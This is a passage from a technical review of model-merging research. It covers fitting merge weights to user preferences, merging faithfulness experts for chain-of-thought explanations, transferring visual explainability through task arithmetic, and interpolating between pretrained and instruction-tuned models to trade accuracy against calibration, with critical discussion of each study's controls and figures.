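One of the researchers, who knew the hypothesis, was the only annotator in the human check. They chose captions in two assigned roles: a picture-book editor who wants short sentences for young children, and a magazine editor who wants vivid prose. They made 100 usable choices in the first role and 89 in the second, then compared captions on new images without knowing which model had written them. As the picture-book editor, they preferred the fitted model 44 times and the uniform merge 8 times, with 48 ties. As the magazine editor, they preferred the fitted model 84 times and the uniform merge 7 times, with 9 ties. In each role, they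 strongly preferred the model fitted to that role over the model fitted to the other. The check shows that the procedure can work with human choices, but not that it captures tastes people actually hold.

### Why accurate weights can give the wrong model

In the quadratic model of two experts described earlier, a user's weights are the right coefficients only if each reward falls by the same amount when its own expert is replaced by the other. Standardising the rewards does not guarantee this, because it equalises how much the scores vary across a set of answers, not how much they fall between experts. Shen and colleagues therefore assume separately that the weights match the coefficients.

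Some rewards overlap, and ten of the 29 summary rewards measure similarity to a reference text. If two of these nearly always rise and fall together, a user's choices don't show which one matters, because any split of the weight between them predicts the choices equally well. The experts trained on the two rewards may still behave differently, so the split can affect the merge. Uniform starting weights also give text similarity more than a third of the total, because so many of the rewards measure it.

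In a test on captions, BPM's merge, which uses the weights directly, was rarely the best available model by BPM's own estimate of what the user wanted. The researchers used BPM's inferred weights to score the 21 experts, the uniform merge and 20 random merges. They picked the highest scorer on half of the inputs and compared it with BPM's merge on the other half. The pick was always a single expert, and it scored higher than BPM's merge in 125 of 126 cases.

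But that estimate only approximates the user's actual preference. When the researchers tried the same kind of selection on summaries, BPM's win rate over the uniform merge was higher than the selected model's by 53.5 percentage points with 100 choices and by 21.8 points with 500. An expert that does very well on one imperfect metric may write poor summaries, and blending it with others may limit the harm.

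Merging itself may lose little quality when the weights are good. For two of the summary personas, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new model on all 29 rewards, using the weights BPM had inferred. Both personas strongly preferred their new model to one trained with equal weights, but neither clearly preferred it to BPM's merge. So DPO's advantage at 100 choices may come mainly from not being limited to the fixed list of rewards.

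The inferred weights are best treated as a first guess. A developer could ask the user to compare outputs from several merges, including the maximum-likelihood one, and from the strongest single experts.

### Spectral Souping

BPM needs a separate scoring function for every reward. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, use the experts themselves as scorers. Expert k's score for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer is under the expert, πₖ, than under the shared reference model, π₀:

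Rₖ(y) = β log[πₖ(y)/π₀(y)]

Here β is a scaling constant from training. The probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B is then

σ(Σₖ λₖ[Rₖ(A) − Rₖ(B)])

Only the coefficients λₖ are unknown, so fitting them is ordinary logistic regression. They can be negative, so the method can steer away from an expert the user dislikes.

The method can update the coefficients after each choice instead of waiting for a full set:

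λ_new = λ_old + (1 − p)SΔ

Here, p is the probability the current coefficients assigned to the user's choice, Δ is the list of score differences divided by β, and S represents the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. Other things being equal, a choice the model assigned a 90% probability moves the coefficients a fifth as far as one it assigned 50%.

To generate text, Spectral Souping usually mixes outputs instead of parameters. It takes a weighted sum of the experts' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

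logit = (1 − Σₖ λₖ) logit₀ + Σₖ λₖ logitₖ

This takes as many computing resources to run as an ensemble. An alternative draws tokens from the reference model and accepts or rejects them according to the experts' probabilities, but it becomes slow when the user's preferences differ greatly from the reference model's behaviour.

Chow and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models with 30 experts for general questions, 32 for writing image-generator prompts and 15 for sleep coaching. Across the test users, the method averaged 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a model trained by RLHF for each user. It also beat Personalized Soups with tuned coefficients. All the test users were simulated by reward models or by a language model with a scoring rubric.

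Performance dropped markedly when the number of experts was cut to around 7 for general questions, 5 for image prompts and 13 for sleep coaching. Since sleep coaching had only 15 experts, adding more might have narrowed its gap to per-user training.

The paper's theory suggests that a soup can come arbitrarily close to a model trained for the user. This assumes that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that, even under this assumption, their bound on the performance gap stays above zero when the experts cover every preference.

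Shen and colleagues compared BPM with an adapted version of the method that used reward scores instead of the experts' probabilities and added task vectors instead of mixing logits. With 100 choices, BPM won 24.3% of decided comparisons on summaries, 15.6% on captions and 33.2% on stories. BPM averages the LoRA factors separately, while the adapted method adds their products, but giving BPM the products as well barely changed the result. The adapted method can also subtract experts and has no prior pulling it towards a uniform merge, and either could explain its lead. On captions, subtraction may matter more, because maximum-likelihood merging, which also has no prior but cannot subtract experts, beat BPM by much less.

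### Evolutionary merging from a user's history

Many users never compare answers but leave a history of headlines, reviews or film tags. Kim, Shin and Kim (2025), in *Personalized Language Models via Privacy-Preserving Evolutionary Model Merging*, use such a history to merge adapters that other users have agreed to share. Their method, PriME, picks the sharing users, usually three to five, whose histories most resemble the new user's. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES then generates sets of coefficients, scores each merge on the new user's past examples, and shifts the next sets towards those that scored best. The searches ran for 30 to 50 rounds.

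The search needs only a score, not a gradient, so it can directly optimise measures such as accuracy or ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference text. It also tests the merged model itself, so it does not need to convert reward weights into coefficients.

Kim and colleagues evaluated the method on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, using Llama-2-7B and 100 test users per task. The table compares the merge alone with three alternatives: no personalisation, putting one relevant item from the user's history in the prompt, and OPPU, which trains a private adapter on each user's history. Higher scores are better except on product ratings, where lower is better.

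| Task and measure | No personalisation | One item in the prompt | Evolutionary merge | Private adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing citations, accuracy | 0.608 | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Tagging films, accuracy | 0.348 | 0.428 | 0.527 | 0.463 |
| Predicting product ratings, mean error | 0.291 | 0.252 | 0.272 | 0.262 |
| Writing headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Writing paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.489 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.490 |
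| Paraphrasing tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.529 |

The merge did very well on film tags. The advertised improvement of up to 45% is over Per-Pcs, an earlier method that assembles pieces of users' adapters. Per-Pcs did worse than no personalisation on four of the six tasks. On the five tasks other than film tags, the merge's gains were small or negative, and a single example in the prompt did better on all of them. Merging and prompting together usually did better than merging alone. The merge beat the private adapter on four tasks, but the researchers copied the private adapter's scores from another study, so small differences mean little.

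The privacy claim is based on how similar the merged model's predictions are to those of the people who shared adapters. The search subtracts a penalty for this similarity, multiplied by a coefficient α. On film tags, raising α to 5 reduced the average similarity by 12% and accuracy by about 3%. A moderate penalty sometimes improved accuracy slightly, probably by reducing overfitting. On tweets, only the two smallest penalties gave a better trade-off than Per-Pcs.

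The penalty makes the merged model less like its sources, but this does not necessarily protect their privacy, because similar predictions are a weak measure of leaked information. Two people can tag films alike without learning anything about each other, and a merged model could reveal a memorised private fact even if its predictions are quite different from its sources' predictions. Kim and colleagues did not try to extract private data from the merged models, and the method offers no formal privacy guarantee. Whoever performs the merge also needs direct access to the shared adapters.

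### Merging or a model for each user

Training a private adapter gives a user a model that isn't limited to a list of rewards, but it requires storage and enough data. The private adapters in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) have 4.19 million parameters each. Storing them for a million users would take 4.19 trillion numbers, compared with 29 million for a BPM-style merge of 29 shared experts.

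But merging doesn't necessarily reduce training. The summary library in Shen and colleagues' study took 2,900 optimiser steps, at 100 per expert, while DPO took 40 per persona. By that count, the library takes fewer steps than DPO only if there are more than about 72 users. The real threshold is probably higher, because each expert step also involved generating 128 answers, while DPO reused existing ones.

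When a user has little data, merging can provide a better starting point than training from scratch. *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) merges the adapters of the two most similar users in a shared bank, with coefficients proportional to their similarity, and then trains a very small adapter on the new user's examples. For users with short histories, compared with a private adapter alone, this raised accuracy on film tags from 41.7% to 44.4%, reduced the mean error on product ratings from 0.243 to 0.198, and raised ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.214 to 0.240.

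Private adapters also have much in common. Sui and colleagues trained adapters for separate users and looked for output directions that recurred. They found 32 directions, 0.8% of the available dimensions, that captured 54–68% of the squared size of the updates for users whose adapters weren't used to find them. Random directions captured 0.78%. Their method, LINEUP, trains a shared set of components on many users together and fits only eight numbers for each new user. It beat both private adapters and MTA on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks. As with stated preferences, training the shared parts jointly worked better than merging parts trained separately.

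The same study suggests that no fixed set of coefficients can fully capture a user. On two classification tasks, the researchers measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would help with a given question. Users showed consistent patterns, but differences between questions from the same user accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation. LINEUP therefore adjusts its mixture for every question.

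Merging is better than per-user training when suitable experts already exist, there are many users and each supplies only a few choices or examples. It also suits services that need to inspect or limit the adjustment, because a cap on one coefficient is easier to enforce than a rule about a newly trained adapter. Per-user training is better when a user has supplied a hundred or more choices and wants something the experts don't cover. Held-out choices can help identify such users. If the fitted weights predict those choices little better than chance, the experts probably don't cover what the user cares about, and changing the coefficients is unlikely to help.

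## Merging to improve the quality of explanations

"Explanation quality" can mean at least three things. An explanation is understandable if its reader can follow it, plausible if the reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats understandability as part of plausibility and adds utility, or whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a better decision.

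An explanation can be faithful to a model's reasoning and still be false, as an example from Sun and colleagues' study of faithful reasoning shows. A Qwen model was asked which wheel would stop a car quicker, with options that included wet and dry brake pads. After training for faithfulness, the model claimed that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and it chose the wet pads. The explanation is easy to follow, but it is false and few drivers would believe it. It still scored 0.92 on one test of faithfulness, up from 0.19 before training, because the model's answer now depended on its reasoning.

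A convincing but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous than a faithful but unconvincing one, because it can stop people from checking. In a user study in Sun's thesis, people judged factual claims with the help of an AI system. They looked at the evidence less often when the system gave a written explanation, though they went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

### Plainer explanations

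Asking a judge to pick the better of two answers mostly measures how plausible the answers seem. This is also true of Personalized Soups, which included an expert model for elementary-level answers in its merges. The judges decided which answer better suited the stated preference, but nobody tested whether a child understood it.

Studies of readability offer more direct measures. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations for readers with different levels of education, and the researchers applied standard readability formulas to them. One of these is the Flesch reading-ease score:

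206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Explanations for more educated readers had longer sentences and lower reading-ease scores, as intended. But the reading-ease formula measures only surface features of a text, so a merged model that split every sentence in half would raise the score without making the ideas any clearer.

Plainer text may also contain more errors. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) compares explanations at four target readability levels, using an automatic metric that deducts points for mistakes. On a hate-speech dataset, all four models lost points on more explanations at the easiest level than at the hardest. For Mistral, the number of explanations that lost points rose from 648 at the hardest level to 822 at the easiest, while their average deduction barely changed. A merge meant to make explanations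 plainer would therefore need to be scored for correctness as well as readability.

### Four ways to disturb a chain of thought

Merging experiments have gone further on faithfulness. They use the tests described earlier, which alter a model's chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer. Lanham and colleagues, who devised these tests in 2023, recorded only whether the answer changed. Sun and colleagues use a finer score:

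score = P(a | question, reasoning) − P(a | question, altered reasoning)

Here a is the model's original answer, and P is its probability among the listed options. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the score is 0.55.

| Test | What happens to the reasoning | Score for a faithful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researchers cut off a third of it and make the model answer at once | High |
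| Added mistake | A helper model replaces one word with its opposite, and the tested model writes the rest again | High |
| Filler tokens | Dots replace every character | High |
| Paraphrasing | A helper model rewords the first part, and the tested model writes the rest again | Zero |

The first three tests destroy some of the content, so an answer that depends on the content should change. Paraphrasing changes only the words, so an answer that depends on the meaning should stay the same. A good result requires doing well on both kinds of test. A model whose answers don't depend on its reasoning gets zero on paraphrasing, the best possible score, but also gets zero on the other three tests. A model whose answers change with every rewording may do well on the first three tests and badly on paraphrasing.

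Each test also has its own weakness. Early answering gives a low score to reasoning that states its decisive point first. In an example about inherited fur colour, the original reasoning began with the key fact and scored 0.00. After training, the model went through the options one by one before choosing one, and the score rose to 0.96. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had stopped settling on an answer first and justifying it afterwards. But the model could also have just changed the order in which it presented its reasoning, and many readers would prefer the key fact at the start.

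The added-mistake test penalises a model that corrects the mistake, since its answer then stays the same. The filler test favours models that cannot answer without written reasoning. Suppose two models both give their answer a probability of 0.95 with normal reasoning. When dots replace the reasoning, the first model's probability falls to 0.90 because it can still recall the fact, and the second's falls to 0.40 because it can't. The first model scores 0.05 and the second 0.55, although the second may score higher only because it has learned less.

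A negative paraphrasing score seems to mean that rewording made the original answer less probable. The published formula is the same for all four tests, but one published example fits only if paraphrasing reverses the subtraction. The reasoning in that example scored 0.99 on early answering, so the original answer must have had a probability of at least 0.99. The same reasoning scored −0.37 on paraphrasing, which the formula as written would allow only if that probability were 0.63 or less. An average paraphrasing score of zero doesn't prove that the answers were stable, because rises and falls on different questions can cancel out.

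### Merging the experts in pairs

Because gains on one test often fail to carry over to the others, Sun and colleagues, who call their training framework FaithMATE, tried merging as a remedy. They took the experts they had trained with DPO, one for each test, and merged them two at a time with task arithmetic:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ(w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂)

The experts were LoRA adapters of rank 64. The researchers merged all six pairs of the four experts for each of three models (Llama3.1-8B, Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B). They scored the merges on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, each with a relevant fact. The table gives the results for Llama.

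| Model | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
| Early-answering expert | 0.1478 | 0.1222 | 0.1538 | −0.0043 |
| Added-mistake expert | 0.1186 | 0.1911 | 0.1628 | −0.0383 |
| Filler-token expert | 0.1674 | 0.1384 | 0.1786 | −0.0107 |
| Paraphrasing expert | 0.1495 | 0.0971 | 0.1752 | −0.0122 |
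| Early answering + filler | 0.3764 | 0.2264 | 0.3799 | −0.0397 |
| Early answering + mistake | 0.3073 | 0.3311 | 0.3078 | −0.0248 |
| Early answering + paraphrasing | 0.2572 | 0.1867 | 0.2828 | −0.0322 |
| Filler + paraphrasing | 0.2520 | 0.2146 | 0.2789 | −0.0314 |
| Mistake + filler | 0.2359 | 0.2495 | 0.2661 | −0.0596 |
| Mistake + paraphrasing | 0.2066 | 0.2262 | 0.2269 | −0.0398 |

Merging the early-answering and filler-token experts roughly tripled the base model's early-answering score, from 0.1208 to 0.3764. The early-answering expert alone reached only 0.1478. All six merges beat both of their component experts on all three damage tests, including tests that neither expert was trained for.

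The gains on the damage tests are too large to be sampling noise. The study gives confidence intervals for the single experts but not for the merges. The early-answering expert gained 0.027 on its own test, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.044, while the best merge gained 0.256.

Merging had the opposite effect on the paraphrasing score. The early-answering and filler-token experts had each moved the score closer to zero than the base model's −0.0222, but their merge moved it further away, to −0.0397. (Another table in the study gives the base score as −0.0144, but the changes listed there fit −0.0222.) For one merge, a shift of this size is close to the noise. But the score moved away from zero in all 18 merges across the three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the merges share experts.

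The two results suggest that merging made Llama's answers depend more on both the meaning and the wording of the written text. The answers reacted 3.1 times as strongly to cutting the text short and 1.8 times as strongly to rewording it. This improved the balance, since sensitivity to missing content increased more than sensitivity to new wording. On Qwen, the same pair worsened the balance. Its early-answering score rose from 0.0264 to 0.1210, a factor of 4.6, while its paraphrasing score went from −0.0079 to −0.0451, a factor of 5.7.

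### Weaker results on Gemma

On Gemma3-4B, the early-answering and filler-token pair was the best on all three damage tests, but most of the other merges gained little.

| Gemma3-4B | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0974 | 0.0367 | 0.1009 | −0.0237 |
| Early answering + filler | 0.1903 | 0.1101 | 0.1970 | −0.0299 |
| Early answering + mistake | 0.1030 | 0.0334 | 0.1120 | −0.0273 |
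| Early answering + paraphrasing | 0.1213 | 0.0620 | 0.1238 | −0.0287 |
| Filler + paraphrasing | 0.1246 | 0.0611 | 0.1371 | −0.0700 |
| Mistake + filler | 0.0844 | 0.0489 | 0.1066 | −0.0464 |
| Mistake + paraphrasing | 0.1090 | 0.0579 | 0.1185 | −0.0459 |

Two merged pairs scored below the base model on a damage test. Merging the mistake and filler experts lowered the early-answering score from 0.0974 to 0.0844. Merging the early-answering and mistake experts lowered the added-mistake score from 0.0367 to 0.0334, although the two experts alone had raised it to 0.0601 and 0.0585. This looks like ordinary interference, in which two helpful updates undermine each other. On Llama, though, the same pair had the best added-mistake score of all.

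Comparisons with Gemma's single experts are less reliable than comparisons with its base model, because the study's tables give conflicting scores for some of the experts. The paraphrasing expert, for example, scores −0.0132 on its own test in one table and −0.0431 in another.

### Combination or just a bigger step?

Sun and colleagues conclude that merging captures a synergy between different faithfulness objectives, and the size of the gains does look like synergy. On Llama, the early-answering expert raised the early-answering score by 0.027, and the filler-token expert raised it by 0.047. The merge raised it by 0.256, more than three times the 0.074 expected if the two effects had simply added up.

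But merging two experts usually also moves the weights further than training either expert did. If two task vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of ρ, their sum is √(2 + 2ρ) times as long as each. That is 1.41 times as long if they are at right angles (ρ = 0) and 1.73 times as long if ρ = 0.5. A scaling coefficient λ above 1 would lengthen it further. DPO may have moved each expert only a short way in a useful direction. If so, scaling up one expert's task vector might have produced the same gain without merging.

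To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare the merge with a single task vector of the same length:

θ = θ₀ + cτ₁, where c = ‖λ(w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂)‖ / ‖τ₁‖

They would repeat this for τ₂, and ideally for a random vector as well. The study includes none of these controls. It also doesn't report the values of λ, w₁ and w₂, so readers can't work out how far the merges moved.

There is some indirect evidence that the size of the step matters. According to Song and Zheng, adding task vectors assumes that the vectors are roughly orthogonal, so that each adds something separate. The best pair here had moderately similar vectors, so adding them would reinforce a shared direction and give a longer sum. The gains on tests that neither expert was trained for are also consistent with a shared direction.

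Size is unlikely to explain everything, though. On Llama, different pairs had the best early-answering and added-mistake scores, so the choice of experts affected which test improved. On Gemma, merging one pair removed an improvement that both of its experts had.

To explain the paraphrasing results, Sun and colleagues suggest that adding the paraphrasing vector cancels gains. When they projected the task vectors onto a few main directions with principal component analysis, the paraphrasing vector pointed nearly opposite to the others. This is weak evidence, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the vectors first, so some vectors must land on opposite sides of the centre even if all of them originally pointed in a similar direction. On Llama, every merge with the paraphrasing expert still beat both of its components on the damage tests.

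### Accuracy is missing

The study doesn't report how often the merged models answered correctly. This matters because losing knowledge can raise the filler score, as in the example with the dots. If merging damaged Llama's ability to answer from memory, its answers would depend more on the written reasoning, and it would look more faithful.

The study reports the experts' accuracy before merging. On OpenBookQA, the base Llama model scored 77.0%, the early-answering expert 78.0%, the added-mistake expert 79.0%, the filler-token expert 83.0% and the paraphrasing expert 87.0%. Training for faithfulness therefore didn't reduce accuracy on these questions. These figures can't be taken as the merged models' accuracy, because merging changed the faithfulness scores far more than training did and may have changed accuracy just as unexpectedly.

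A follow-up should measure accuracy both with normal reasoning and with dots replacing it. If accuracy stayed high with reasoning and fell only with dots, the merged model would have come to rely on its reasoning without losing its ability to solve the questions. The follow-up should also report how long the merged models' reasoning is, since early answering removes more text from a longer chain.

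### What the lack of a gold measure means

Even with all these controls, nobody could check the scores against the truth, because there is no direct record of what determined a language model's answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to validate the tests. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, points out that tests like these can be seen as measures of self-consistency. The tests compare a model's behaviour across situations, and a model can be consistent without its text describing the computation behind the answer.

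The results therefore support the claim that some merges made the model's answers depend more on the reasoning it had written, on one set of multiple-choice questions, but not the broader claim that merging makes explanations more faithful. A developer who picked a merge by its average over the four tests would also be implicitly favouring sensitivity over stability. Three of the tests give higher scores for sensitivity and only one for stability, so large gains on the three would outweigh the loss on the fourth.

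Without a gold measure, the best available check is a test not used to train the experts. For the early-answering and filler-token pair, the two such tests are added mistakes and paraphrasing. The added-mistake score more than doubled on Llama, which supports the merge, but the paraphrasing score got worse, which counts against it.

Sun and colleagues had two quite different measures that they didn't apply to the merges, CC-SHAP and the unlearning test described earlier. CC-SHAP compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the reasoning. Computing time may be the reason they left these measures out. Early answering took 0.043 seconds per question, while CC-SHAP took 5 minutes and the unlearning test 20 minutes.

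The unlearning test is worth including in a follow-up, because experts trained on it improved most consistently. They raised scores on the other measures in 47 of 55 comparisons across both question sets, but none of the merges included such an expert. Sun's thesis cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant content also changed the scores substantially, so this test isn't a gold standard either. The thesis reprints the merging study without changing its scientific content and adds no new merges.

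Sun also reviews attempts to establish ground truth about whether reasoning is faithful. One group had experts label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, and another built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken. These cover only particular tasks, but testing a merged model on them would be more informative than a fifth test that alters its text.

### Transferring visual explanations

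*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers and includes several controls that the language experiment lacks. It uses a version of CLIP that divides each image into 49 patches. The model names the object and scores how much each patch contributed to that decision. The explanation is a map of the important patches, with no text.

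The researchers fine-tuned this model twice on ImageNet, once for classification only and once for classification and explanation together. The correct maps for the second run came from Kernel SHAP, which hides different combinations of patches and estimates how much each one matters. It used 500 altered copies of each image. Subtracting one model from the other gives what the researchers call an explainability vector, which they add to a classifier fine-tuned on another dataset:

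θ = θ_target + λ(θ_with − θ_without)

Both models in the subtraction had learned to classify ImageNet images, unlike with a task vector, so their difference should mostly contain what the explanation training added.

The researchers tested one vector with λ = 0.7 on ten datasets, including car models, traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. The last row of the table shows results for models trained directly on explanations for each dataset.

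| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with SHAP | Top patch matches | Overlap of top ten patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target classifier alone | 0.890 | −0.145 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| With explainability vector | 0.886 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.279 |
| Trained directly on explanations | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.248 | 0.328 |

The vector barely reduced accuracy and achieved 89% of the improvement in rank correlation that direct training gave. For finding the single most important patch, it achieved only about half of the improvement. An overlap of 0.279 means roughly four of the ten highlighted patches matched SHAP's. The SHAP reference is noisy, since a second run on the same model had an overlap of only 0.211 with the first.

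Yoshikawa and colleagues also tried other vectors in place of the explainability vector, on a slightly different set of ten datasets. A random vector of the same length gave a rank correlation of −0.144, compared with −0.147 for no vector and 0.204 for the real one. This rules out the possibility, left open by the language study, that any vector of that length would have worked. The test doesn't compare combining two experts with taking a larger step along one expert's vector, because there is only one explainability vector. The last six of the model's twelve layers accounted for most of the effect.

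In another control, the researchers retrained the vector on shuffled maps, pairing each image with another image's explanation. This vector still achieved 96% of the original vector's improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of its improvement in finding the top patch. Much of what the vector transfers is therefore a general pattern, perhaps that patches near the centre tend to matter, and a smaller part depends on the image.

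The SHAP maps describe the classifier before it was edited, so agreement with them doesn't show that the model's maps are faithful to the edited model. To test this, the researchers covered patches in order of the importance the maps gave them and measured how the edited model's predictions changed. Across four measures on each of ten datasets, the model's maps matched or beat new SHAP maps of the same edited model in 36 of 40 comparisons, and beat random maps in all 40. This test is the visual equivalent of damaging a chain of thought, except that the edited model's accuracy is known.

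The quality of explanations improved on all ten datasets as the coefficient λ rose, levelling off at about λ = 0.8. Accuracy stayed within 5% of the original classifier's up to λ = 1, except on car models, where good explanations were already possible at λ = 0.6 or below.

The breadth of the source data seems to matter. Yoshikawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) tried all 56 ordered pairs of eight smaller datasets in the first version of the study, *Transferring Visual Explainability of Self-Explaining Models through Task Arithmetic*. Transfer worked between related datasets, such as two sets of digits or two of satellite images. Explanations got worse when the vector came from textures or satellite images and the target was digits. A vector learned on handwritten digits sharply reduced accuracy on cars. The vector from ImageNet, which is far more varied, improved results on nine of ten targets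 in that version and all ten in the current one.

The same design could work for language models. A developer would train two experts on the same questions, one for correct answers only and one for correct answers with faithful reasoning, and add the difference to a third model. This would remove much of the general improvement in accuracy from the faithfulness experts' task vectors. It is unclear whether the design would transfer, since written explanations, unlike patch maps, have no fixed form.

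Yoshikawa and colleagues also tried to predict which transfers would succeed, using six features that need no explanations from the target dataset. With the ImageNet vector, predicted and actual reductions in explanation error correlated at 0.92 across the ten held-out targets. When they tried to predict transfers from a source dataset the predictor had not seen, none of the 40 versions they tested met their criteria.

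## Merging to keep answers correct, calibrated and varied

The simplest merge for steering needs only one expert, an instruction-tuned model. A developer moves its weights part of the way back towards the pretrained model, which gives θ₀ + λτ with λ between 0 and 1. This is meant to reduce the side effects of alignment, the training that makes a pretrained model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Alignment can lower scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning (the "alignment tax"), and it tends to make a model overconfident and repetitive.

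### Measuring calibration

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it picks. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90%, but it gets only 42 right (70%). On the other 40 its confidence is 50%, and it gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

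A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that guesses at random on a ten-option test and gives each option a 10% probability has an ECE of about zero.

### Between the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2026) measured how instruction tuning changed eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose in four models and fell in four. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all eight, by factors of 3 to 27. On graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the larger Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%, while accuracy hardly changed.

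They then merged each pair of models, varying the mixing weight in steps of 0.1. They mostly used SLERP on the full weights, which is almost the same as plain interpolation when the two models' weights are this close. The table shows part of the sweep for Gemma 3 12B. The instruction test checks requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. A higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

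| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following instructions | Hard maths | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% | 46.8% | 45.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 52.9% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
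| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the merge had higher MMLU-Pro accuracy than both parents, and its ECE was between theirs. Hu and colleagues call such points Pareto-superior, but that holds only for these two measures. The same merge lost almost half of the instruction-tuned model's ability to follow instructions and 17 points on hard maths. Hu and colleagues chose the best coefficient using the test questions, but this inflates the result very little, since the curve is smooth and λ = 0.5 scored 44.1%.

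A coefficient of 0.9 seems to give a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration. It lowers the scores for instructions and hard maths by about one point each, raises MMLU-Pro by 1.6 points and reduces ECE by a fifth. But a developer who measured only accuracy and calibration would miss the drop in the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, about two-thirds of the way to the pretrained model's score.

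Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download, but their figures don't quite support this. All nine merges of Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma 12B merges scored slightly higher than both parents on a test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, but the relevant comparison for someone deploying a merge is with the instruction-tuned model it would replace.

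The best result came from Gemma 3 27B at λ = 0.9. It beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, the science questions and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and tied with the instruction-tuned model on hard maths. It lost three points on instructions, but its ECE improved from 0.478 to 0.341. The safety tests did not include this model. On BBH, every 4B and 12B merge scored below its instruction-tuned parent.

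The same small step lowered scores more in the other model families. At λ = 0.9, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 71.4% to 56.8% on instructions and from 49.0% to 35.8% on hard maths, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.0% to 39.2% on instructions. Some of these scores may be unreliable. For Qwen2.5 7B at λ = 0.4, SLERP and linear interpolation should give nearly the same model, and their MMLU-Pro scores were 45.1% and 45.2%. But their instruction scores were 44.9% and 27.0%, which suggests a problem in the evaluation.

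Raising λ above 1 does not strengthen alignment. When Hu and colleagues did this with Gemma 12B, accuracy and calibration both got steadily worse, and at λ = 2 the model scored close to chance on MMLU-Pro.

### Why accuracy can rise above both parents

Hu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that instruction tuning drives the weights into a sharp minimum of the loss and that interpolation moves them back towards a flatter region. Rame and colleagues found that merging two close models is nearly equivalent to mixing their outputs, which suggests another possible explanation. If, on a two-option question, the instruction-tuned model gives option A 90% and the pretrained model gives option B 70%, averaging their logits gives A only 66%. If the pretrained model had instead given A 70%, the average would be 82%. Confidence therefore falls most where the two models disagree, and these are probably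 the harder questions. Accuracy can rise as it does in an ensemble, because each model corrects some of the other's errors.

Temperature scaling, the obvious alternative to merging for calibration, divides the logits by a constant fitted on labelled examples. This lowers confidence without changing which option ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled data and can't improve accuracy, but they give no experimental comparison. If better calibration is the only goal, temperature scaling is the safer method to try first because it doesn't affect instruction following or refusals.

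Merging can also restore variety, which rescaling confidence scores cannot do. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained parent and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one.

### Joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other

Interpolation applies one coefficient to the whole network. In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) instead take the first i layers from the aligned model and all later layers from its base, with no averaging. They hypothesized that the lower layers have more to do with variety of wording and the upper layers with variety of content.

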